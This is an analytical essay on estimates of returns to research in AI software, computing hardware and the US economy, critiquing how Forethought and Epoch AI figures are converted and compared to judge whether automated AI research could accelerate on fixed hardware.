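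One could also measure progress by an engine's odds of winning. Under the Elo formula, those odds double with every 120 points if a draw counts as half a win, so the return would be 0.68. That number is as valid as 0.82, but comparing it with 1 would be meaningless, because doubling an engine's odds does not double the number of copies that fit on a chip.

### From training cost to running cost

Training a language model takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the amount of training data. Running it takes computing power in proportion to the parameters alone. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best way to use more computing power for training is to increase parameters and data by the same factor.

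If better algorithms make training four times as efficient, a company can reach the old performance with half the parameters and half the data, and the model costs half as much to run. But if the improvement cuts the cost of every operation to a quarter, running costs also fall to a quarter. Forethought therefore assumes that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a two- to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, so k lies between 1/2 and 1.

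This conversion turns the 1.4 for image recognition into a range of 0.7 to 1.4, and Forethought settles on about 1. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 because developers can reduce running costs after training, for example by removing unneeded parameters or training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation).

The available measurements support the upper end of the range for k. For image recognition, Forethought quotes OpenAI's findings that runtime efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds similar rates for the two, once cheaper hardware is excluded. However, its runtime figure comes from only two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

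Prices are a poor measure of runtime efficiency. The same paper cites falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) quotes a 280-fold fall in two years for models at the level of GPT-3.5, and warns against comparing it directly with a measure of training efficiency. That fall is about 2.8 natural log units a year, and dividing it by OpenAI's input growth of 1.15 log units a year would give a return of about 2.4.

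Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, changes in pricing and more spending on training. Companies can cut the cost of running a model to about a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much computing power to train it, either through distillation or by training a small model on more data than usual. They can do this with methods they already have, so the saving doesn't necessarily come from new research.

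### Two doubling times for image recognition

Researchers also disagree about how fast training efficiency has grown. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much computing power was needed to train a model to match the performance of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, on the ImageNet image-recognition test. By 2019, it took 44 times less, which means that efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

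Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI instead fitted a statistical model to many image-recognition systems of different sizes and abilities. They estimated one average rate for all of them, a doubling every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

The number of authors in the field doubled about every 13 months, so whether the growth ratio is above or below 1 depends on the choice of method.

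| Doubling time for efficiency | Source | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 0.82 |
| 9 months | Epoch AI's central estimate | 1.45 |
| 4 months | Fast end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.3 |
| 25 months | Slow end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.52 |

The comparison is rough because the count of authors runs to 2022, while OpenAI's data end in 2019. Still, the published range of 0.82 to 2.42 for image recognition doesn't include any uncertainty in the 9-month figure, so the real uncertainty is wider.

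A fixed threshold measures how little computing power researchers now need to match an old result, which may be a poor guide to newer and larger models. Calculating an average requires simplifying assumptions about how computing power affects performance. Erdil and colleagues consider neither method fully satisfactory.

Forethought has another reason to use the 16-month estimate when hardware is fixed. As computing power grew, researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale, some of which would not have worked on smaller systems. Holding performance at AlexNet's level excludes most of these gains, which would no longer be available if hardware stopped growing.

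### Gains that depend on scale

A simple method of sorting a list takes about n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n log₂ n. No single number describes the improvement, because the better method is about 100 times as efficient for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as efficient for a million.

Efficiency gains also differ between tasks and between levels of performance. Forethought reports that sample efficiency on Atari games doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score required. With the number of reinforcement-learning authors doubling every 18 months, the ratio of efficiency growth to author growth would be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8. In a survey of algorithms outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm types had barely improved in decades, even on very large problems, while about a quarter had an average efficiency doubling time of less than a year.

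*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributed most of the progress it measured to scale-dependent changes. The team used different amounts of computing power to train several designs, including a modern transformer, a transformer without the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one step at a time).

When a software improvement saves more computing power at larger scales, growth in hardware can look like progress in software. Suppose that a new design with computing power C performs as well as the old design with C^1.1. It saves a factor of C^0.1, which is 100 at 10^20 operations and about 250 at 10^24. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The saving in those runs would then grow by a factor of 4^0.1, or about 15% a year,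 even without any further improvement in software.

An estimate of r would include that 15% as a gain from research, even though the gain would disappear on fixed hardware. This problem is separate from the shortage of experiments.

The gains also differ between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the computing power of frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold. It also estimates that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computing power they needed to reach the same capability. Dividing the shared gain by one company's research effort would leave out whatever that company discovered and kept secret.

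### Sixfold gains for language models

Estimates of efficiency growth for language models have risen. A 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 models found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or grew by 0.99 natural log units a year. Ho and Whitfill assumed that it tripled each year, or grew by 1.1 log units, and this assumption gave the return of 0.96 for OpenAI's mix of staff and computing power.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. On this scale, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

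capability = m ln F + b

The slope m measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures how good the software is. To estimate m, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with each family trained using a single recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's gain with computing power alone would have required about six times as much of it (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

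A sixfold gain per year is a growth rate of 1.79 in natural logs. Dividing that rate by input growth of 1.15 gives a return of 1.6 instead of 0.96, even though the data on research effort are the same.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because the slope is uncertain. If less of the rise in capability is due to computing power, more of it must be due to software.

| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Yearly efficiency gain | Return with input growth of 1.15 logs |
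|---|---|---|
| Slope from all models | 2.7-fold | 0.86 |
| Slope from LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 1.2 |
| Average slope of the three families | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Average slope, tracking the most efficient models | 9-fold | 1.9 |
| Slope from LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 2.6 |

The figure in the top row is probably too low. Newer models have both better software and more computing power, so fitting a single slope to all of them wrongly attributes some of the software gains to computing power. Ho and colleagues are also suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold, which would put the return anywhere from 0 to 3.4. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes published estimates of 3- to 60-fold.

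Two other problems affect every row. The method counts only the computing power used in the final training run, so gains from using more computing power to generate training data would look like better software. It also assumes that software progress saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

Even sixfold gains do not settle whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. With a labour share of 1/3, the labour-only return is 0.52 in units of training efficiency. To exceed the threshold, efficiency would have to grow:

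- about 32-fold a year if doubling it doubles research labour;
- about 5.6-fold a year if doubling it quadruples research labour;
- about 1,000-fold a year if doubling it raises research labour by only 41%.

The sixfold estimate is just high enough in the second case and far too low in the others.

### Capability scores

Efficiency measures track the resources needed to reach a given level of performance. Capability scores measure the performance itself, but doubling a score has no natural meaning because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 and its predecessor o1 scores 2.28, a difference of 10%. On the Epoch AI index based on the same method, they score 147 and 143, a difference of 3%.

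Taking an exponential removes this problem but requires a choice of unit, as with chess ratings. One option is training compute, which gives the sixfold gain. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a certain success rate. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Multiplying 3.69 by the slope of 0.168 gives a k of 0.62, so the sixfold gain in efficiency becomes a threefold gain in task length. The return falls from 1.6 to 0.97, although both calculations use the same models, benchmarks and research effort. Neither return can be compared with 1 until someone shows how much research labour a doubling of training efficiency or of task length provides.

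Capability scores also mix the effects of software and hardware. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, but only about 0.3 units of that came from software. Attributing the whole gain to software research would raise the estimated return from 1.6 to about 2.8.

The scores also do not measure running costs. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch AI index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Reasoning models achieve part of this gain by computing for longer. If a better model needs ten times as much computation per task, a fixed stock of chips can complete only a tenth as many tasks.

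Some measures leave out reasoning gains almost entirely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Anthropic also uses a capability index, which reflects that later training. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

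A return based on loss would therefore show almost no progress between the three Claude models. The index would show some, but it relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, so its points are not interchangeable with those on Epoch AI's public index. Such scores may also become less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

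### Has intelligence grown too slowly to matter?

Some people prefer to measure software by how intelligent it makes an AI system. This could lower the return, because intelligence seems to have grown more slowly than efficiency. At constant training compute, a year of software progress adds about 0.3 units of capability, a third of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Few users would call that a sixfold increase in intelligence. If intelligence doubles half as often as training efficiency, a return of 1.6 becomes 0.8.

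A more intelligent researcher may be worth more than several extra copies of a less intelligent one, especially on problems the weaker one cannot solve. Forethought argues that most of AI's growing economic importance has come from new capabilities rather than from cheaper versions of old ones. Companies can use better training methods to make an existing model cheaper, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or to build a more capable model at the same cost.

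These arguments concern two factors in one calculation:

return in research labour = return in efficiency × doublings of intelligence per doubling of efficiency × doublings of labour per doubling of intelligence

If each doubling of efficiency yields half a doubling of intelligence, and each doubling of intelligence is worth four doublings of research labour, a return of 1.6 in efficiency becomes 3.2 in research labour. If each doubling of intelligence is worth only one doubling of research labour, the same return becomes 0.8. Judging whether research will accelerate therefore requires knowing both how fast intelligence grows and how much extra intelligence is worth. The choice of unit for intelligence cancels out, because a unit that makes its growth look slower also makes each doubling more valuable.

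It would be simpler to measure research labour directly, by testing how much research successive models produce on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues come closer to this by estimating that each index point makes AI research about 9% more productive, but their estimate is for research that people still direct.

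## How did an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition become 1.2 for future AI research?

Epoch AI estimated a return of 1.4 for image recognition by fitting a model to an average growth rate of training efficiency and a count of authors. Forethought considers this estimate the best evidence available and makes five adjustments to it to reach a median return of 1.2 for automated AI research.

| Step | Change | Result | Kind of step |
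|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | – | 1.4 | Starting figure |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Change of unit |
| Developers improve models after training | × 1.45 | 4 | Change of unit |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Correction for missing inputs |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Correction for missing inputs |
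| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Forecast |

The changes of unit redefine a doubling of software. The corrections remove progress that came from growth in hardware, which a count of authors does not include as an input. The forecast adjusts the estimate for the time when AI might take over the research.

Forethought gives its estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median of 1.2 to three times it, and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, consistent with the roughly 60% chance Forethought gives that progress will accelerate after the initial jump.

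### From training efficiency to research labour

A company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model with the same chips. The factor of 2 is Forethought's estimate of how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments.

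Davidson reached a similar figure in a comment on Greenblatt's estimate. According to the evidence he cites, doubling the compute used to train a model increases its output per unit of running compute by one to two doublings. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model, which brings the total to about two doublings.

Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Small experiments may not show how much better a frontier model becomes at research. The human studies compare people, so using them requires assuming how much training compute a difference in human ability corresponds to. The choice of factor matters because the same calculation gives 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

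The factor of 1.45 covers fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). Forethought thinks these could matter a lot, partly because they can make models think faster, but that their returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same. The figure is a judgement about how these two considerations balance.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular areas. But calculating a return from a one-off gain requires knowing how much research it took. The step also adds output without adding the effort behind it. This doesn't affect the estimate if research on post-training grew as fast as the number of image-recognition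 authors, but if it grew faster, 1.45 is too high.

### Two deductions for fixed hardware

Forethought lowers the return only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of extra experiments, because the number of experiments near the size of the best models was not rising anyway. It adds that post-training research depends less on large experiments.

The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months divided by the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. Forethought attributes the difference to easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.

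Multiplying by 9/16 replaces Epoch AI's rate of progress with the slower one and lowers the starting figure from 1.4 to 0.8. Dividing the slower rate by the growth in authors gives roughly the same result, so Forethought could have started from 0.8 and skipped this step. The final 1.2 therefore depends on Epoch AI's count of authors but not on its measure of progress.

The evidence that scale explains the gap is weak. Epoch AI's confidence interval easily includes 16 months, so the two doubling times may differ by chance or because of the methods. In addition, Hernandez and Brown held performance constant rather than the scale of hardware, and the computing power needed to reach that performance kept falling.

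The deduction could also be too small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few scale-dependent innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, holding hardware fixed would remove a larger part of that gain. With a factor of 0.48 instead of 9/16 (0.56), Forethought's median would be 1.

### A forecast of worsening returns

Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in AI software, and Forethought expects software to become more like other fields. It assumes that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before reaching its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero by then. Since r starts at 1.7, each tenfold improvement lowers it by 0.17. Epoch AI estimates that training algorithms improve tenfold about every two years, so Forethought allows for three such improvements by 2030 and subtracts 0.5.

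Under this rule, r is proportional to the remaining distance, so using up three of the ten factors lowers r by 30%, whatever its starting value.

The distance is largely guesswork. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train, whereas a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. AI training could therefore become 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. Forethought then estimates how far learning could improve beyond the human level, for instance with better data or fewer biological constraints. Its full range for the distance is 6 to 16 factors of ten, which would reduce the return by 2030 to 0.85 at the low end and 1.4 at the high end.

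Forethought's range also describes the distance at the moment AI takes over the research, but the deduction treats it as the distance today. Forethought's version of the simulation that starts from today's AI uses a median distance of 14 and a median r of 1.7. From those values, the straight-line rule would lower r to about 1.3 after three tenfold improvements, instead of 1.2. Anyone quoting Forethought's median r should check which version it comes from, because 1.7 applies to the present and 1.2 to the start of full automation.

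The other problem makes the deduction too small. The 1.4 is an average for 2012 to 2022, so if returns have been falling all along, it applies to about 2017. At one tenfold improvement every two years, software had improved by another 3.5 factors of ten by 2024. Including these in the deduction lowers the 1.2 to about 0.9, or the 1.3 to about 1.1.

### Why 1.4 and 1.2 are so close

The forecast amounts to a 30% cut, so all five adjustments are multiplications. The two upward steps multiply the return by 2.9, which alone would have raised it from 1.4 to 4. The three downward steps multiply it by 0.3, which alone would have lowered it to 0.4. Together, the five steps multiply it by 0.86, which turns 1.4 into 1.2.

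The two figures are close because large adjustments happen to cancel. Their closeness is not evidence for either figure, since the calculation contains no separate measurement of the return to AI research. The same steps would have turned the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range, 0.82 and 2.42, into 0.7 and 2.1.

Reducing any one of the multipliers by a sixth would lower the median to 1. Forethought's range is wide enough to cover an error of roughly a factor of one and a half in each of the five multipliers, if those errors are independent, as well as the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate.

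Forethought also describes Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software as broadly consistent with its median of 1.2. Those estimates have not gone through any of the five steps, so they should be compared with the original 1.4. A footnote in one version of the paper mislabels two of them, giving 1.6 for Boolean satisfiability and 3.5 for "problem solvers". The 1.6 is for reinforcement learning, and the 3.5 is for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, as Forethought had correctly reported in March 2025.

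### A larger deduction for computing power

Forethought intends its 1.2 to measure the return to labour alone, but Epoch AI calculated its 1.4 by attributing all the progress to researchers, including the part that came from growing computing power.

The size of the correction depends on how quickly the number of useful experiments grew. With Forethought's labour share of 0.5, the conversion from a researcher-based ratio to a labour-only return gives these multipliers:

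| Growth in useful experiments | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A third as fast as the number of researchers | 0.75 |
| As fast as the number of researchers | 1/2 |
| Twice as fast as the number of researchers | 1/3 |

Forethought's reduction from 4 to 3 is therefore right if useful experiments doubled only once for every three doublings in the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill also use a multiplier of 1/3, but they get it from a labour share of about a third.

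The next table repeats Forethought's calculation with the larger deductions. It is an illustration, because the multipliers come from a formula rather than from data on image-recognition experiments.

| | Forethought's 0.75 | Multiplier of 1/2 | Multiplier of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the two upward steps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments fixed | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Scale of hardware fixed | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
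| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Either change moves the median below the threshold of 1. If the range still extended a factor of three in each direction, the probability of a return above 1 would fall from 58% to about 40% with a multiplier of 1/2, and to about 20% with a multiplier of 1/3.

Forethought's reason for a smaller deduction is serious, because no deduction would be necessary if only the largest experiments mattered. But most of the authors in Epoch AI's count probably never trained one of the largest models. Their work may have depended on smaller experiments, which did become more numerous as computing power grew.

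Someone might also object that the two hardware deductions remove some of the same progress. Leaving out the factor of 9/16 would give a final return of 1.4 with a multiplier of 1/2, and 0.9 with a multiplier of 1/3. So the larger deduction for experiments is not enough to settle the question.

### Counting efficiency alone

Forethought's range of 1 to 2 for runtime efficiency comes from an appendix that starts from the same 1.4 but does not count gains in capability. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on this narrower measure.

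However, the appendix leaves out the deductions for fixed experiments, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns, so its range is comparable to the 4 in the main calculation, not to the final 1.2. Applying the same three deductions would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Acceleration at Forethought's median therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as cheaper.

A direct measurement of runtime efficiency gives a similar result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that after five years ShuffleNet, a compact neural network, matched AlexNet's performance with 18 times less computing power per use. Comparing this gain with the growth in authors gives a growth ratio of 0.87. The measurement already holds performance fixed, so the factor of 9/16 is unnecessary. The other two deductions lower the ratio to about 0.5, or 0.9 if methods applied after training double the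 return. OpenAI warns that it had few data points and covered only a few tasks.

### The range from March 2025

Five months before the estimate of 1.2 appeared, Forethought had published a best guess of 1 to 4 for the return to AI software research. The guess relied on Epoch AI's estimates and on a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm had become 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives a return of 4.

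Forethought warned readers to treat this figure of 4 with particular caution. Most programmers and computer science graduates do not design new algorithms, so their number may have grown faster or slower than the research effort behind these gains.

The range also allows for improvements after training and for new capabilities, each of which might double the return. Forethought then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant. The return would be near the bottom of that range if progress needs large experiments, and higher if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot.

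Forethought did not cut the estimate further, because AI researchers might get more out of each experiment. For example, they could remove bugs beforehand and stop each run once they had the answer. They might also learn from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

The later calculation deducts slightly more for hardware, multiplying the return by 0.42 instead of 0.5. Its result is still in the upper half of the March range because it applies that deduction to a return of 4, the top of the original range. The March range also doesn't allow for returns getting worse by 2030. With the later calculation's 30% cut, it would run from 0.35 to 1.4.

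## Can the published figures be put on one scale?

Some of the published figures can be put on one scale, with extra data or assumptions. The most useful scale for judging whether AI research would accelerate on fixed hardware is the labour-only return in units of research labour. This is the number of times the research labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles when cognitive effort doubles. Research would accelerate if it is above 1. The table shows what the main published figures measure before any conversion.

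| Subject | Return | Research input | Output | Effort | Method | Computing power for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | Research spending ÷ graduate pay | Productivity | Yearly | Fall in output per researcher, λ set to 1 | Not separated |
| US economy, refitted | 0.25 | Research spending ÷ graduate pay | Productivity | Yearly | Full fit | Not separated |
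| Chess | 0.82 | Tests | Runtime efficiency | Yearly | Full fit | Partly counted, through tests |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Authors | Training efficiency | Yearly | Fit to one growth rate | Grew, not counted |
| Language models | 1.9 | Papers | Training efficiency | Yearly | Fit to one growth rate | Grew, not counted |
| Language models, OpenAI data | 0.96 | Staff and computing power | Training efficiency | Yearly | Growth ratio | Counted |
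| Language models, Greenblatt (corrected) | 0.90 | Labour | Training efficiency | Yearly | Growth ratio × labour share | Counted, then held fixed |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | Programmers and graduates | Runtime efficiency | Yearly | Growth ratio | Not counted |
| Computing hardware | 7 | Chip research spending | Computing power per dollar | Cumulative | Ratio of doublings | Not separated |
| Graphics chips | 5 | Chip research spending | Computing power per dollar | Cumulative | Ratio of doublings | Not separated |
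| AI software, March 2025 | 1–4 | Mostly researchers | Cognitive output | Cumulative | Judgement from several estimates | Grew, not counted |
| Automated AI research, August 2025 | 1.2 | Cognitive labour | Research labour | Cumulative | Five adjustments to the image-recognition figure | Held fixed |

The figures for algorithms, hardware and AI software all appear in Forethought's report of March 2025. The 1.2 comes from its later simulation.

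### Converting the estimates for AI

Converting a return in training efficiency requires three more numbers: the growth of computing power for experiments, the labour share, and how many doublings of research labour each doubling of efficiency brings. The next table applies the same assumptions to five estimates. Each doubling of efficiency brings two doublings of labour, as Forethought assumes. Where a study counted only authors or papers, computing power is assumed to have grown at the same rate as that count. In Greenblatt's estimate, labour doubles every year, with no discount for duplicated work, to match the OpenAI staff counts.

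| Estimate | Labour share 1/3 | Labour share 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, authors | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| Language models, papers | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI data, efficiency tripling each year | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI data, efficiency growing sixfold each year | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt's growth rates | 0.72 | 1.2 |

All five estimates are above 1 if the labour share is a half, but only two are if it is a third. If each doubling of efficiency brought only one doubling of labour, every estimate would halve and none would reach 1. The shared assumptions therefore matter at least as much as the differences between the studies.

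The estimates based on counts of authors and papers are the least certain, because nobody has published the growth of computing power for experiments in those fields. If that computing power grew twice as fast as the counts, the estimated returns would be 33% to 40% lower.

Forethought's 1.2 is already on this scale, but it is not a sixth estimate, because Forethought derived it from the image-recognition figure.

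The chess estimate cannot be converted because a better chess engine does no research, so there is no amount of research labour to assign to each doubling of its efficiency. The same is true of SAT solvers, linear programming and most other algorithms. These estimates can still suggest how quickly ideas run out in mature software, but only by analogy.

For reinforcement learning, the obstacle is missing data. Someone would first have to find out how much computation each round of practice took.

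A reader who knows the chip industry's labour share could convert the hardware estimates into labour-only returns for chip research. Those returns would describe how better chips feed back into research, which a scenario with fixed hardware excludes.

### American productivity and software efficiency

Epoch AI cites the estimates of 0.32 and 0.25 for the American economy alongside its software estimates, as evidence that returns in other fields might be substantially lower. But doubling productivity is a very different achievement from doubling training efficiency, so a reader cannot conclude from these figures that ideas are four to six times easier to find in software.

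Productivity doubles when the whole economy produces twice as much from the same labour and capital. At the average American growth rate of 1.41% a year, this takes about 49 years. Training efficiency for image recognition, which covers only one kind of program, doubled in about nine months.

Suppose software did work worth 5% of all costs in the economy. Doubling its efficiency would then raise overall productivity by about 3.5%, so doubling productivity would take 20 doublings of software efficiency. Software research with a return of 1.4 in its own units would have a return of only 0.07 in productivity units. Someone who compared 0.07 with 0.32 would conclude that software ideas were unusually hard to find, even though nothing about the research had changed.

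Comparing β instead of r does not help, because β also depends on the unit of output. Bloom and colleagues calculate a β of 3.1 for the economy, and the median for image recognition is about 1. In units of productivity, the software figure would be about 20.

It is more meaningful to compare each return with its own threshold. In the model where the economy reinvests its output, with an exponent of 0.3 on capital, the threshold is 0.7, so a return of 0.32 is a little under half of what explosive growth requires. The image-recognition estimate is between 0.7 and 2.8 times its threshold, depending on how much research labour better training provides. That range makes no allowance for experiments. These ratios don't change with the unit, but they describe different feedback loops.

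The economic estimates are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, calculated how far productivity growth per researcher had fallen over most of a century, and compared this with the rise in productivity over the same period. Erdil and colleagues consider this method prone to error in general but accurate enough in this case. In their own fit, they estimate λ instead of fixing it, and get a λ of 1.33, a β of 5.42 and a return of 0.25.

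When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4, and in theory it is infinite, because λ and β can each come close to zero. Excluding the negative cases lowers the standard error to 0.056, but this assumes that extra research speeds up progress.

Economists estimate productivity growth as the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. For China, one study found productivity growth of 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another dataset implies growth of around zero. If research effort had grown by 10% a year, the ratio of productivity growth to research growth would be 0.36 using the study and around 0 using the other dataset.

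### Computer chips and AI software

Forethought argues that a return of 1 to 4 for AI software would put it "on footing not that different from hardware", where the estimates are 7 and 5. Both sets of figures measure doublings of output per doubling of research, but they differ in almost every other way.

The hardware estimates use cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research, while the software range relies mostly on counts of people. If real spending had grown by 7% a year and researchers' real pay by 2%, the number of researchers would have grown by about 5% a year. The returns of 7 and 5 per doubling of spending would then be about 10 and 7 per doubling of researchers. Using cumulative instead of yearly spending would make little difference if spending had grown steadily for decades.

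Forethought itself gives reasons why the estimated hardware returns may be too high. Chips became cheaper partly because workers gained experience and factories grew larger, but the estimates count all of the improvement as a result of research spending. If a third of the improvement came from these other sources, the 7 would fall to 4.7 and the 5 to 3.3. Research outside the semiconductor industry also contributed, which would make the estimates too high only if it grew faster than semiconductor research, and too low if it grew more slowly.

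According to Forethought, much of the extra spending on chip research paid for more expensive experiments instead of more researchers, but a software intelligence explosion depends on research labour. If labour had a weight of 0.3 in chip research, the labour-only returns would be about 2.1 and 1.5, before any deduction for experience and larger factories.

The two outputs also differ in a way that favours software. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 includes an upward adjustment of up to twofold for new capabilities. The hardware figures measure only computing power per dollar, although cheaper computing power also lets companies train more capable models. The same twofold adjustment would raise the hardware returns from 7 and 5 to 14 and 10. Without such adjustments, the returns are 5 to 7 for hardware and about 1.4 for image recognition.

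Forethought also points out that software may have improved about as quickly as hardware in recent decades. That is plausible, but similar rates of progress imply similar returns only if research effort also grew at similar rates.

Estimates that measure different things can easily match. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for about four decades, it doubled about 20 times, so the growth ratio is about 5. The estimate for graphics chips is the same, although it used a different input, output and period.

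### Algorithms in general

Forethought gets its return of 4 for algorithms by dividing yearly efficiency growth of 28% by yearly growth in research input of about 7%. The 7% comes from three American series for 1970 to 2014. If efficiency grew by 28% a year throughout those 44 years, counting the doublings of efficiency and of research input gives a separate return for each series.

| Research input | Growth, 1970–2014 | Doublings of input | Return |
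|---|---|---|---|
| Programming jobs | 12-fold | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Master's degrees in computer science | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Bachelor's degrees in computer science | 25-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Part of the difference from 4 arises because dividing yearly percentages works well for small growth rates but exaggerates the return when one rate is much larger than the other. With growth of exactly 28% and 7%, counting doublings gives 3.6 instead of 4.

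A more serious problem is that the 28% is the growth rate for the median type of algorithm. Nearly half of the types in the survey had barely improved, so the median lies just above that group. If the survey had included somewhat more types that never improved, the median growth rate and the return would both have been close to zero. About a quarter of the types doubled in efficiency in less than a year, and the same calculation would give them returns above 10.

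None of these figures is the return to research on a particular type of algorithm, because the calculation always divides by growth in the entire programming workforce, regardless of how much effort went into that type. An algorithm might show no progress because improvements were hard to find, because it was already close to the best possible, or because nobody was trying to improve it.

The 28% is also only for very large problems, with a billion items of data. A survey of smaller problems could have found a lower return from the same research.

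### Averaging the figures

Averaging the returns in the main table would give a number without a unit. For example, the square root of training efficiency describes the same history as training efficiency equally well, but using it instead would halve the return for image recognition and change the average.

The spread from 0.25 to 7 does not measure uncertainty either, because the estimates answer different questions. Even with perfect data, the returns for productivity and chip prices would differ. The same OpenAI data give returns that differ by a factor of four: 1.3 for staff, 0.96 for staff and computing power together, and 0.32 for labour with computing power fixed.

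Epoch AI notes that its medians for four kinds of software are all above 1, and calls it very plausible that returns to software research are too. This comes close to informally pooling the estimates. But the four medians measure different kinds of efficiency, and they all come from the same statistical method and the same prior, so a fault in either could affect all four.

Other figures depend on each other more directly. Averaging the 1.4 for image recognition, Forethought's 1.2, and the midpoint of Forethought's range of 1 to 4 would count much of the same evidence three times.

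Even independent estimates of the same quantity need to be averaged with care. Suppose two studies, both with λ at 1, estimate returns of 0.5 and 2. The average return is 1.25, which suggests acceleration. But the corresponding values of β, 2 and 0.5, also average 1.25, which implies a return of 0.8. Averaging logarithms avoids this contradiction, giving a return of 1 whether we average the returns or the values of β.

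A pooled estimate would need to convert every figure to the same input and output and include the uncertainty in each conversion. Averaging does not cancel errors in a conversion that the estimates share. If four estimates each have an independent error of about a factor of 1.5, and all use a conversion that is uncertain by a factor of 2, each has a total uncertainty of about a factor of 2.2. Averaging all four reduces this only to about 2.1. The pooled estimate would also have to allow for real differences between fields and for the possibility that automated AI research is unlike any of them.

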